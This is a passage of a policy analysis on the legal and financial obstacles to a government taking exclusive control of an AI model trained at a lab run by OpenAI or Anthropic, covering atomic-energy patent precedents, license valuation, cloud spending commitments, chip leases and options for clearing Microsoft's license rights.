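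Compensation was slow and modest. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues held a 1940 US patent on using slowed neutrons to produce radioactive substances. Their representative claimed $1.9 million in 1948, and the commission paid $300,000 in 1953 (Turchetti, *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay*, 2006). Each inventor who was paid received about $28,000 after taxes. Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953) reported that the sum covered the partial revocation of the patent and the government's past use of the invention. Turchetti describes the patent as one of only two that received compensation.

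Secrecy made the inventors' case harder to prove. A lawyer for the commission acknowledged that the government knew how it had used their inventions, while the applicants largely did not. Microsoft would have a similar problem if it had to prove the value of a classified Model B it had never seen.

The act's treatment of a license holder is even less encouraging. The Dutch company Philips had the exclusive right to exploit Fermi's process in Europe. When it learned of the settlement, it asked the commission for about $20 million and received nothing. This is weak evidence of how Microsoft would be treated, though, because Philips's rights were in Europe and the act revoked American patents.

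Owners did better in court. In *Hobbs v. United States* (5th Cir. 1967), an engineer sought compensation for two valves he had invented for the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. The Atomic Energy Commission's board had refused to pay, reasoning that the government already had a free license to use the valves. The court reversed because the act had also ended Hobbs's right to license other companies. Federal funding of the work could reduce his compensation but not eliminate it. By the same reasoning, a government that already had a license to Model A would still have to pay OpenAI if it ended OpenAI's right to sell the model to others.

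According to *Fletcher v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the act required just compensation for a revoked patent, but the commission could grant or refuse an "award" to an inventor whom the act prevented from getting a patent. Congress could draw a similar line for AI by requiring full compensation for licenses to existing models and making payments discretionary for models that a partner had only hoped to receive.

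Congress relaxed the monopoly in 1954, and the rule in the U.S. Code's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports* has since covered only inventions used in atomic weapons. Reviving the earlier monopoly for AI would take a new law that covers model weights and trade secrets as well as patents.

### What a license might be worth

Suppose, as an illustration only, that a partner's license brings it $5 billion a year in profit and the government takes it over on 1 January 2028. Microsoft's license runs through 2032, so a license with the same end date would have five years left. The lost profits would add up to $25 billion, but a buyer would pay less than that today for money it would receive over five years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, with each year's profit arriving at the end of the year, the license is worth about $19 billion:

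5/1.1 + 5/1.1² + 5/1.1³ + 5/1.1⁴ + 5/1.1⁵ ≈ 18.95

If the steel case governs, the government owes nothing, even though the partner has lost the same $19 billion.

The ship case supports a calculation of this kind, but it doesn't automatically entitle the owner to everything it hoped to earn. Brooks-Scanlon wanted the difference between the ship's market value and the installments it still owed. At the lower court's figure of $200 a ton, that would have been about $1.3 million. The government had offered about $443,000, based on materials and past payments. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both methods and told the lower court to find what a willing buyer would have paid for the contract at the time, given the risks of war and the chance of late delivery. It also required interest if the government paid late. On a $19 billion license, two years' delay at 5 percent interest would add nearly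 $2 billion.

A buyer of an AI license would consider other risks, such as a rival releasing a better model in 2029 or a general safety law restricting the licensed one. A 20 percent discount rate to reflect those risks would reduce the value to about $15 billion. The buyer would also ask how much of the profit depended on the license. If the partner could earn $3 billion of the $5 billion with its own models or another company's, the license would add only $2 billion a year and would be worth about $7.6 billion at a 10 percent discount rate.

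Infobae reported that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in fiscal 2026, but that figure can't be used as the yearly profit in this calculation. It consists of OpenAI's cloud bills and revenue-share payments, and much of it isn't profit because Microsoft has to buy chips and electricity to provide the cloud services. Microsoft could also keep receiving this revenue if the government canceled only the license, since OpenAI could go on renting Microsoft's computers and sharing its revenue.

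The $24.1 billion also excludes most of what Microsoft earns from the license. Customers who buy Copilot or use OpenAI's models through Azure pay Microsoft, not OpenAI. A court would need to know the profit on those sales and how much of it Microsoft would keep if it switched to other models. The license could be worth much more or much less than one year of OpenAI's payments.

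## Would cloud spending commitments stop the company from working for the government?

Anthropic's spending commitments could make running a government lab expensive for the company, but they wouldn't forbid it. None of the reported terms requires Anthropic to train its models only on a partner's machines. Its chip leases could cause more trouble, because a default could make a large debt due at once. OpenAI has published far fewer of its terms.

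### How a minimum works

Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services from May 2026 to April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference, whether the cause is weak demand for Claude or a government lab. Anthropic can't cancel the contract unless Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint.

Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon doesn't prevent it from training models elsewhere, and it already trains on Google's chips too. But if Anthropic moved work from Amazon's machines to the government's, it might still have to pay Amazon for capacity it no longer used, while the government paid for the chips at its site. If Anthropic had to supply those chips itself, it would pay for both.

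It isn't clear whether Amazon adds up the spending every year or only at the end of the contract. If it does so only at the end, Anthropic could use less capacity in 2029 and make up the difference in 2034.

### The latest totals

The latest figures come from the amended filing of 10 November 2026, in which Anthropic raised its minimum spending commitment to Microsoft from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion and said the total could reach $49.2 billion, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* attributes the increase to an agreement for more computing capacity. The table's contract periods and cancellation terms come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, an account of the 2 November amendment.

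| Partner | Minimum | Period | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall and can cancel only for a material breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only for Microsoft's breach, or block by block for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

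The three minimums add up to $278.5 billion, or about $35 billion a year if Anthropic spread each one evenly over its contract. Together they make up less than a third of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, which Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts at $900.9 billion. Nearly all of that is for computing, and $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, Anthropic also expected to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts, which it did not include in the $900.9 billion.

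Some of these commitments are easier to get out of than others. In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that about 80 percent of the $518 billion Anthropic then planned to spend either couldn't be cancelled or was owed regardless of use. Anthropic could drop the remaining $100 billion or so. Much of this was probably a deal with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, which Anthropic could largely cancel on 90 days' notice. By November, Anthropic could also end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which had failed to lease a building in time, though Anthropic said it didn't currently intend to.

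The figures for OpenAI's commitments come from announcements and press reports. In October 2025 it committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and the next month it announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon. It has since raised its Amazon commitment by $100 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*, which relays reporting by The Information. OpenAI also has a $300 billion contract with Oracle. It has not published what it would owe Microsoft or Amazon if it spent less than it promised.

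Headline figures like these may overstate what a company owes. The same article put Anthropic's commitment to Google at about $200 billion, but the minimum in Anthropic's filing is $121.3 billion. Much of the difference is probably capacity that Anthropic expects to buy but hasn't committed to paying for. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic expected to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on chips from Google and other providers, for delivery from 2028 to 2031.

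### Moving a tenth of the training

Suppose Anthropic moves a tenth of its training to a government site. According to Sean, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year at that pace. If half of that went to training, which is only an assumption, a tenth of the training would cost about $2 billion a year.

How much of the $2 billion Anthropic would waste depends on its other plans. Suppose all the work comes off Amazon's machines, and Amazon checks Anthropic's spending each year against an even share of the minimum, $11 billion. If Anthropic had planned to spend exactly $11 billion, it would use $9 billion of services and pay another $2 billion for services it didn't use, or $10 billion over five years. If it had planned to spend $14 billion, it would still spend $12 billion and owe nothing extra. It would also owe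 nothing extra if it used the freed machines for other work, such as answering customers' requests.

Anthropic would probably have found other uses for any computing capacity it freed in 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent about $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter alone. Moving a tenth of its training would have freed about $500 million of capacity that quarter, so Anthropic could have rented that much less short-term capacity and nearly erased its operating loss.

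That might not be true by the time a lab opened in 2028. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is about 80 percent more than Anthropic's recent annual pace. Anthropic (2026) also expected multiple gigawatts of Google's new tensor processing units (TPUs) to start coming online in 2027. If demand for Claude grew more slowly than this capacity, Anthropic would already have idle machines, and moving training to the site would idle more of them.

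The lab's work might also add to Anthropic's commercial training rather than replace it. If the government paid for Model B and Anthropic kept all its commercial training where it was, no cloud capacity would become idle. Anthropic would mainly be giving up its researchers' time.

### Who pays for idle capacity

Energy Department labs usually run on cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government pays the operator's allowable costs and often a fee. Anthropic would probably have to pay for its unused cloud capacity unless the government agreed to share the cost.

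The Federal Acquisition Regulation's cost rules let a contractor recover the cost of idle capacity if the capacity was reasonable when the contractor acquired it and the contractor can't reduce it by renting it out or selling it. The rules are stricter for completely unused facilities, and normally limit payment for them to about a year.

Anthropic would have more trouble showing that the cost belonged to the lab's contract. It bought the capacity for its commercial business before the lab existed, and the bill would go to the parent company rather than to the subsidiary running the site. Anthropic could argue that the government's work had caused the shortfall, but the government could reply that idle machines in an Amazon data center did not benefit the lab.

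The two sides could settle this before signing, and the regulation lists idle capacity among the costs that may need an advance agreement. The usual fee wouldn't cover a $2 billion shortfall, because operators of Energy Department labs typically earn tens of millions of dollars a year or less. A company that expected such a shortfall might refuse the contract, even though its agreement with Amazon allowed it to accept.

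### Leased chips and Broadcom's notes

Anthropic leases many of the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one arrangement, which covers more than a gigawatt of TPUs. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Investors committed $34.5 billion, and the racks are their collateral. The chip company Broadcom supports $30 billion of that debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom may take over the lease or have someone sell the racks to repay the investors.

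Anthropic therefore couldn't bring these racks to a government site and give the government title to them. Someone would have to buy them from AI XPV Platform first, probably with the investors' consent. Buying other chips would be simpler for the government. The investors' collateral is hardware, and Epoch AI describes no claim by them on a model that Anthropic trains with it.

Broadcom has separately agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. The loan could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year lease of TPU capacity, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Anthropic covers part of the rent by giving Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later, and receives no cash. Rijo found that the notes normally carry 9 percent interest a year, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Unpaid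 interest is added to the debt each quarter, so after five years a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9 percent or $1.90 billion at 13 percent.

The reported terms don't restrict where Anthropic trains its models. But Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could make a substantial part of its lease payments due immediately and limit its use of the notes to cover them. It has also put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. If a government lab took so many researchers from Anthropic that the company's commercial revenue fell, Anthropic might eventually miss a payment. The lab's operator would then have a parent in financial trouble, whose performance guarantee would be worth much less. Anthropic isn't close to that point, since it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments before its public offering.

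The conditions on Amazon's investment are a smaller problem. Chips at a government site might not count toward the capacity levels that trigger the rest of the investment. But Anthropic would still be taking the Amazon capacity it had promised to buy, so the move is unlikely to delay the money much.

### Terms that may exist

When Anthropic made its April 2026 deal with Amazon, it called Amazon Web Services its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". If the contract makes that a requirement, Amazon could object when too much training moved elsewhere. "Primary" probably doesn't mean that Amazon must receive most of the money, because Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Google is larger and covers a shorter period, as Hindustan Times noted. The Google commitment averages about $16.5 billion a year, against $11 billion for Amazon. Moving a tenth of Anthropic's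 training to a government site would also be unlikely to change which company was its primary provider.

Like Amazon's notes, Anthropic's credit agreement with its banks might limit the sale of major assets. Such agreements commonly let lenders demand repayment if someone new takes control of the borrower, which could matter if the government took over Anthropic. But a contract to run a lab would leave the founders in control. Lenders might have an argument about Model B if Anthropic's subsidiary owned it briefly before the government did.

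Bank lenders probably couldn't block the project for long. Anthropic had $14.8 billion of undrawn credit at the end of September, and it could afford to repay whatever it owed the banks and give up the credit line.

Loan agreements also often have a cross-default clause, which lets a lender demand repayment if the borrower defaults on a debt to someone else. If Anthropic's financing agreements had such clauses, one missed chip payment could let several lenders demand repayment at once. The published terms of Anthropic's cloud contracts don't include a similar clause or a right for a partner to approve where Anthropic trains.

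### Government work in a partner's data center

Anthropic could reduce a shortfall by doing the government's work on capacity it had already promised to buy. For example, its subsidiary could train Model B in a secure part of an Amazon data center, and the government could reimburse the cost. The spending would count toward Anthropic's $110 billion minimum if the contract allowed purchases by a subsidiary for a government customer to count.

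Classified work would need separate, approved machines, and Amazon might not count them as part of the capacity Anthropic had committed to buy. A priority order could put the government ahead of Amazon's other customers, but it wouldn't make a commercial data center secure enough for classified work.

Amazon would also own the building and the chips, so the site would no longer be government-owned. It might still qualify for a management and operating contract, because those contracts also cover facilities that the government controls but does not own. A long lease of a separate hall, with government guards and encryption keys, might give the government enough control. But the government would depend on Amazon for power, repairs and the next lease. If Amazon declined to renew in 2033, the government could take Model B's weights but would have to find other machines. If the operator had written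 the training code for Amazon's Trainium chips, engineers might have to rewrite much of it.

The government could instead put its own chips in a partner's building. Anthropic already uses sites where the chips and the building have different owners. According to Epoch AI, AI XPV Platform's TPU racks will go into data centers owned by project companies and leased by Fluidstack, a cloud company. Under a similar arrangement, the government would keep its chips when the lease ended. But because the partner would supply only space, power and maintenance, much less of the bill could count toward Anthropic's minimum spending commitment.

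The government would also have to check who else had rights in the building. At Lake Mariner, one of the data centers in Epoch AI's account, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying rent. If the government rented space there from Fluidstack, Google could become its landlord during a training run.

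## How could partner rights be cleared by agreement before a lab opens?

Microsoft could sign a waiver of its claim to Model B before training starts. If it refused, the government could hire an operator that OpenAI doesn't control, which would take longer but wouldn't need Microsoft's consent.

The government can secure the powers to hold, use and change Model B through a contract with the operator that gives the government title to the model and requires its delivery. The partner's rights mostly threaten the other two of the five powers, which are to exclude others and to act alone. The table assumes such a contract, with OpenAI as the AI company.

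| Option | Excluding others and acting alone | Main cost | Who signs besides the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from a model no partner can claim | Secures both if the operator has no cloud partner | A weaker starting model | The operator |
| Separate operating company | Probably secures both if OpenAI neither controls the company nor gets Model B back | Time to hire staff and build systems | The company, and OpenAI if it supplies Model A |
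| Waiver for the named site | Secures both within the waiver's limits | Whatever Microsoft asks in return | Microsoft, OpenAI and the operator |
| Buyout of the license for site-made models | Secures both more durably | Perhaps billions of dollars | Microsoft, OpenAI and the operator |
| Partner as subcontractor or co-owner | A subcontract can secure both; co-ownership leaves the partner in | Dependence on the partner, or shared control | Microsoft and the operator |
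| Wait for the license to expire | Secures both from 2033, unless the companies extend the license | Up to five years | Nobody |

### Doing without the partner's signature

The operator could start Model B from an open-weight model. Microsoft would have no special claim to that model, but the government couldn't keep anyone else from using it. It could restrict access only to what the operator added. Open-weight models have generally been weaker than the best commercial ones, so the operator would need more computing power to match them. Training from scratch would avoid the shared starting point but take even more computing power.

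A starting model free of partner rights isn't enough if OpenAI's subsidiary runs the lab, so the operator must be free of partners too. Even then, the plan could fail if an engineer carelessly used Model A to grade Model B's answers, or if the open-weight model had itself learned from OpenAI's models. OpenAI would be more likely than Microsoft to complain, but a lawsuit from OpenAI could also delay the lab.

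The government could instead hire a separate company and have OpenAI license Model A to it. OpenAI can grant that license without Microsoft's consent, at least under the published terms. Model B would then be derived from Model A, but OpenAI wouldn't own Model B and so couldn't pass rights in it to Microsoft.

An OpenAI subsidiary probably wouldn't be separate enough, judging by OpenAI's failed plan to buy Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools. In May 2025, Windsurf agreed to negotiate a $3 billion sale only with OpenAI. The exclusivity period expired in July, and Google licensed Windsurf's technology and hired its founders, according to Garfinkle (2025), in *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*. heise online's *OpenAIs acquiration of Windsurf fails, bosses and developers move to Google* reported that OpenAI hadn't wanted Microsoft to gain automatic access to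 Windsurf's technology. A commentary, Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal*, blamed the collapse on OpenAI's failure to get Microsoft's agreement. Garfinkle mentions no such cause, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published the contract they had then.

If those accounts are right, Microsoft's license at the time covered companies that OpenAI bought, and it would presumably have covered one that OpenAI set up to run a lab. Microsoft and OpenAI have since changed their contract twice, but neither announcement mentions narrowing the license in this respect.

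The separate company would need its own payroll and code, and OpenAI executives could not be in charge of it. It should also record where each piece of code came from, which models were used to generate or process the training data, and who had access to each saved copy of Model B. Without those records, it would struggle to rebut a claim that OpenAI's staff had built the model. OpenAI could also undo the separation by negotiating a right to take Model B back for its own use, since Microsoft's license might then cover it.

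A company that OpenAI doesn't control also couldn't expect OpenAI to provide the usual performance guarantee. The government might have to accept a weaker guarantor or carry more of the risk itself.

### What a waiver would have to say

A waiver would let OpenAI's own subsidiary run the lab, with its best staff and Model A, and would end most of the argument about whether Microsoft's license reaches the site. In plain words, Microsoft would have to agree to the following:

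- Neither Microsoft nor any company it controls has, or will acquire, a right to hold, use, copy, sell or receive Model B or any other model first trained under the lab contract.
- The same applies to anything derived from those models, including retrained versions, copies saved during training and models trained on their answers.
- Model B's use of Model A's weights or code gives Microsoft no claim to Model B.
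- Microsoft gets no right to methods or code from the site until the government has released them to OpenAI in writing.
- If Microsoft receives a copy of a site-made model, it will delete the copy and let the government check.
- Microsoft won't seek damages from OpenAI for agreeing to these terms.
- The waiver binds anyone who takes over Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft and OpenAI can't cancel it without the government.

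The clause on derived models matters because Model B wouldn't stay the same for long. If the waiver named only Model B, Microsoft could still claim a version that the government retrained in 2031. Microsoft would also keep its ordinary license to any commercial model that OpenAI trained on Model B's answers.

The clause on improvements that OpenAI takes back from the site would probably be the hardest to negotiate. Microsoft wouldn't want to lose its rights to a commercial model because OpenAI had used one training method from the site. A workable compromise would let the government decide which methods leave the site, and let Microsoft's ordinary rights apply to whatever OpenAI built with the methods it released. The government would then have to review improvements quickly, or OpenAI would lose much of its reason to run the lab.

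The waiver has to cover affiliates on both sides. A subsidiary such as GitHub, Microsoft's software development platform, might hold its own rights, and OpenAI might move part of the lab's work into a company it forms or buys after signing. The waiver should also define the site by its contract, not its street address. Otherwise Microsoft might regain its claim if the operator finished training Model B in a second building.

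Copies need their own clause because OpenAI's promise doesn't control what Microsoft does with a model it already has. The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure* relays Wired's reporting that the Pentagon experimented with OpenAI's models in 2023, when OpenAI's policies still prohibited military use. Microsoft declined to confirm this but said its Azure OpenAI Service had become available to the US government that year under Microsoft's terms of service. If a saved copy of Model B had already reached Microsoft, the government would want Microsoft itself to promise to delete it. The waiver wouldn't cover Microsoft's copy of Model A unless that copy was explicitly included, and Microsoft would charge far more to include it.

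A waiver could still fail in practice. Microsoft might insist that the waiver end if OpenAI or the government sold access to Model B, and the two sides might disagree about whether charging another agency for access counted as a sale. Microsoft might also benefit from what OpenAI's researchers remembered, without breaking any term.

### What Microsoft has been willing to give up

A waiver has to state what Microsoft gives up, and a concession for government work can fall short of that. For example, the October 2025 clause on national security customers, applied to Model B, would have let OpenAI choose another company's cloud but left Microsoft's license in place.

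Another term in OpenAI's October announcement is a better precedent. Microsoft agreed that its rights would no longer cover OpenAI's consumer hardware, so it has been willing to remove a whole category of work from the license. But consumer hardware matters much less to Microsoft than a frontier model, and Microsoft made this concession in a deal that also gave it a large Azure order and longer-lasting rights to models.

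In April 2026 Microsoft gave up something bigger, its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling them (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). That share had been 20 percent, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The same account says that Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, negotiated the changes personally over a few weeks, so Microsoft is willing to trade away a valuable right and can do it quickly.

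But exclusivity was already weakening. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses before the amendment. Microsoft might have had to sue its most important AI supplier to defend the right it sold. It would not have to sue over Model A, which it already runs.

Microsoft also values access more than exclusivity. Two days after the companies announced the amendment, Nadella told analysts that Microsoft would have a frontier model "royalty-free" until 2032 and that "we fully plan to exploit it", according to Stocktwits' *Why Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Feels 'Very Good' About New OpenAI Deal*. The loss of exclusivity allowed Microsoft's rivals to sell the same models, but Microsoft's own products could fall a generation behind if it lost access to OpenAI's best model.

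If OpenAI could keep a model from Microsoft by training it at a government site, Microsoft would also worry that OpenAI might send its best researchers there and leave Microsoft with a license to weaker models. Microsoft would therefore probably want a limit on how many researchers OpenAI could move, or a promise that OpenAI would keep releasing commercial models of a certain quality. It might also ask for a license beyond 2032. OpenAI might readily agree to a longer license, but the government would then have to share Model A, and OpenAI's later commercial models, with Microsoft for longer.

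Microsoft would give up much less by waiving its rights to Model B than to Model A. It wouldn't have a copy of Model B, its claim would be uncertain, and it couldn't sell a classified model to ordinary customers. A waiver signed in 2027, before anyone knew how good Model B would be, would probably cost less than one signed in 2030.

### Buying out the license for site-made models

In a buyout, the government would pay Microsoft to permanently end its license to everything made under the lab contract. Unlike a waiver, which might depend on conditions such as the lab remaining noncommercial, a buyout should be unconditional, so that the government could later move Model B, lend it to an ally or hire a new operator without renegotiating.

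The price should reflect both how much Model B might earn Microsoft and how likely it is that the license covers the model at all. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Model B would add $2 billion a year to Microsoft's profits from mid-2030 to the end of 2032. With a 10 percent discount rate and each year's profit arriving in December, those profits would be worth about $3.4 billion on 1 January 2028:

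1/1.1³ + 2/1.1⁴ + 2/1.1⁵ ≈ 3.36

If both sides thought there was a 50 percent chance that the license covered Model B, the claim would be worth about $1.7 billion. Microsoft might hold out for more if the government had already built the site and needed Microsoft's signature to open it. The government's best reply would be that it could bar delivery of Model B by law and might owe Microsoft nothing. The government would be in a stronger position if it negotiated before paying for the building.

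A buyout may not clear all of Microsoft's rights. If OpenAI did the early training runs for Model B in its own data center, Microsoft could say that the model wasn't site-made and that the buyout didn't cover it. OpenAI would also have to sign the agreement, because otherwise it would still owe Microsoft whatever it had promised about new models. Congress would have to provide the money, which might make the price public and help the next partner set its own.

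Anthropic's partners have fewer rights to give up, since none is known to hold a license like Microsoft's. The government might need only a letter from each partner confirming that its hosting and sales contracts don't cover models made under the lab contract. Amazon and Google would sign as parties to those contracts, not as shareholders. The partners could still bargain hard, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through their clouds.

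### Bringing the partner inside

Some proposals for a government AI project would make the cloud companies partners in it. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would be running such a project by 2027 or 2028. He suggested that it might be a joint venture between the major cloud companies, the AI labs and the government, similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

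Aschenbrenner didn't say who would own the models, but his examples suggest that the companies would eventually share the benefits. Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner, and he expected AI companies to pursue civilian uses similarly after the most dangerous period. He acknowledged in a footnote that private companies would have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction. He noted that companies help make parts of nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a complete one. But a cloud company that hosted Model B in a joint venture would possess the complete model.

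Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, reached a similar view after interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and data center executives. They favored the Department of Energy as the lead agency, possibly through a consortium of federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), but thought the project would have to be a public-private partnership. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run it well day to day.

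Harris and Harris proposed that private investors keep funding AI development, in large part because of its cost. They expected the biggest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 percent of federal discretionary spending. Investors would receive profits from any resulting models that the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the models.

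That plan would deny the government exclusive control of Model B, because investors could sell it too. The government could instead reserve Model B for itself and let the partners sell a weaker version, as long as that version wasn't trained on Model B's outputs.

The practical reason to include the partners is that they already have the chips, the power contracts and the people who build data centers. Pooling the country's computing power under one organization could by itself bring the growth of AI training forward by about a year, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. A government that shut out Amazon, Google and Microsoft would give up much of that gain.

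But their existing buildings may be less useful than they look. Harris and Harris knew of several teams studying whether an existing data center could be retrofitted to withstand theft by a hostile state, and the teams' preliminary answer was no. Harris and Harris didn't name the teams or publish their work, so this is weak evidence. If the teams are right, the government would need new data centers anyway, and could pay a cloud company to build and run them without offering it a share in the model.

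Co-ownership would be much riskier. Under US law, each co-owner of a copyright can normally use the work and license it to others non-exclusively without the other owners' consent, though it has to share the profits from licensing. A co-owner of a patent doesn't have to share them. If Microsoft co-owned Model B, the government would therefore need a contract that took away most of a co-owner's usual rights. A joint company that owned Model B would avoid this problem, because Microsoft would own shares in the company and not the model. But Microsoft would probably want a vote on the company's decisions, and the government could then no longer act alone.

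A subcontract fits exclusive control better. Microsoft would supply buildings, power or chips for a fee, and the subcontract would include the waiver. The work could help persuade Microsoft to sign, though the government might have to open the subcontract to other bidders. The risk is that the lab becomes dependent on its supplier, since a company that runs the lab's only data center has a strong bargaining position when the contract is up for renewal.

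These are still proposals. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, found that as of May 2026 the labs hadn't merged, Congress hadn't provided the trillions of dollars he predicted, and the government hadn't used the Defense Production Act for such a project.

### Waiting until 2033

A government could also let Microsoft's license expire and open the lab in January 2033 instead of January 2028. This would avoid negotiating with Microsoft, but five years is a very long time in this field, and other countries and companies would keep developing AI in the meantime.

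A less drastic version would follow the original schedule and withhold every copy of Model B from Microsoft until the license ended. It would fail if a copy leaked or if Microsoft persuaded a court to order delivery.

Either version would fail if OpenAI and Microsoft extended the license again. To guard against that, the government could have OpenAI promise in the lab contract that no extension would cover models made at the site, and Microsoft wouldn't have to sign that promise. The rights of Anthropic's partners have no known expiry date to wait for.

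### What a negotiator should demand to see

The companies' contracts probably contain confidentiality clauses, so OpenAI or Anthropic may need its partners' permission to show them. The government should ask for them well before it commits money to a site. From OpenAI, its negotiator should demand:

- The full October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, the April 2026 amendment and any side letters. The most important clauses are the definitions of "affiliate" and "OpenAI IP", the wording that licenses future models, whatever remains of the research IP terms, and the rules on copies after 2032.
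- A record of the weights, code and documents that Microsoft has received, and where it keeps them.
- Amazon's investment and distribution agreements, for any promise about future models.
- The contract for running o3 at Los Alamos, with any consent that Microsoft gave. If that consent exists, it's the closest thing to a model for the waiver.

From Anthropic, the negotiator should demand:

- The hosting and sales contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for terms on future models, exclusivity, delivery of weights and what happens after termination.
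- Unredacted copies of the investors' rights agreement, the financing agreements, the bank credit agreement and the chip lease, for vetoes, limits on selling assets and cross-default clauses.

Whichever company runs the lab should also provide:

- A list of its subsidiaries that shows which of them signed each partner contract. Anthropic filed a list of subsidiaries with its registration statement, according to Rijo, so it would only have to add the contracts.
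- The employment and invention agreements of everyone who would move to the site.
- A statement, signed by the chief executive, that names everyone with a present or future right in Model A or its successors, with a duty to update it.
- The signed waivers themselves, before any of Model A's weights arrive at the site.
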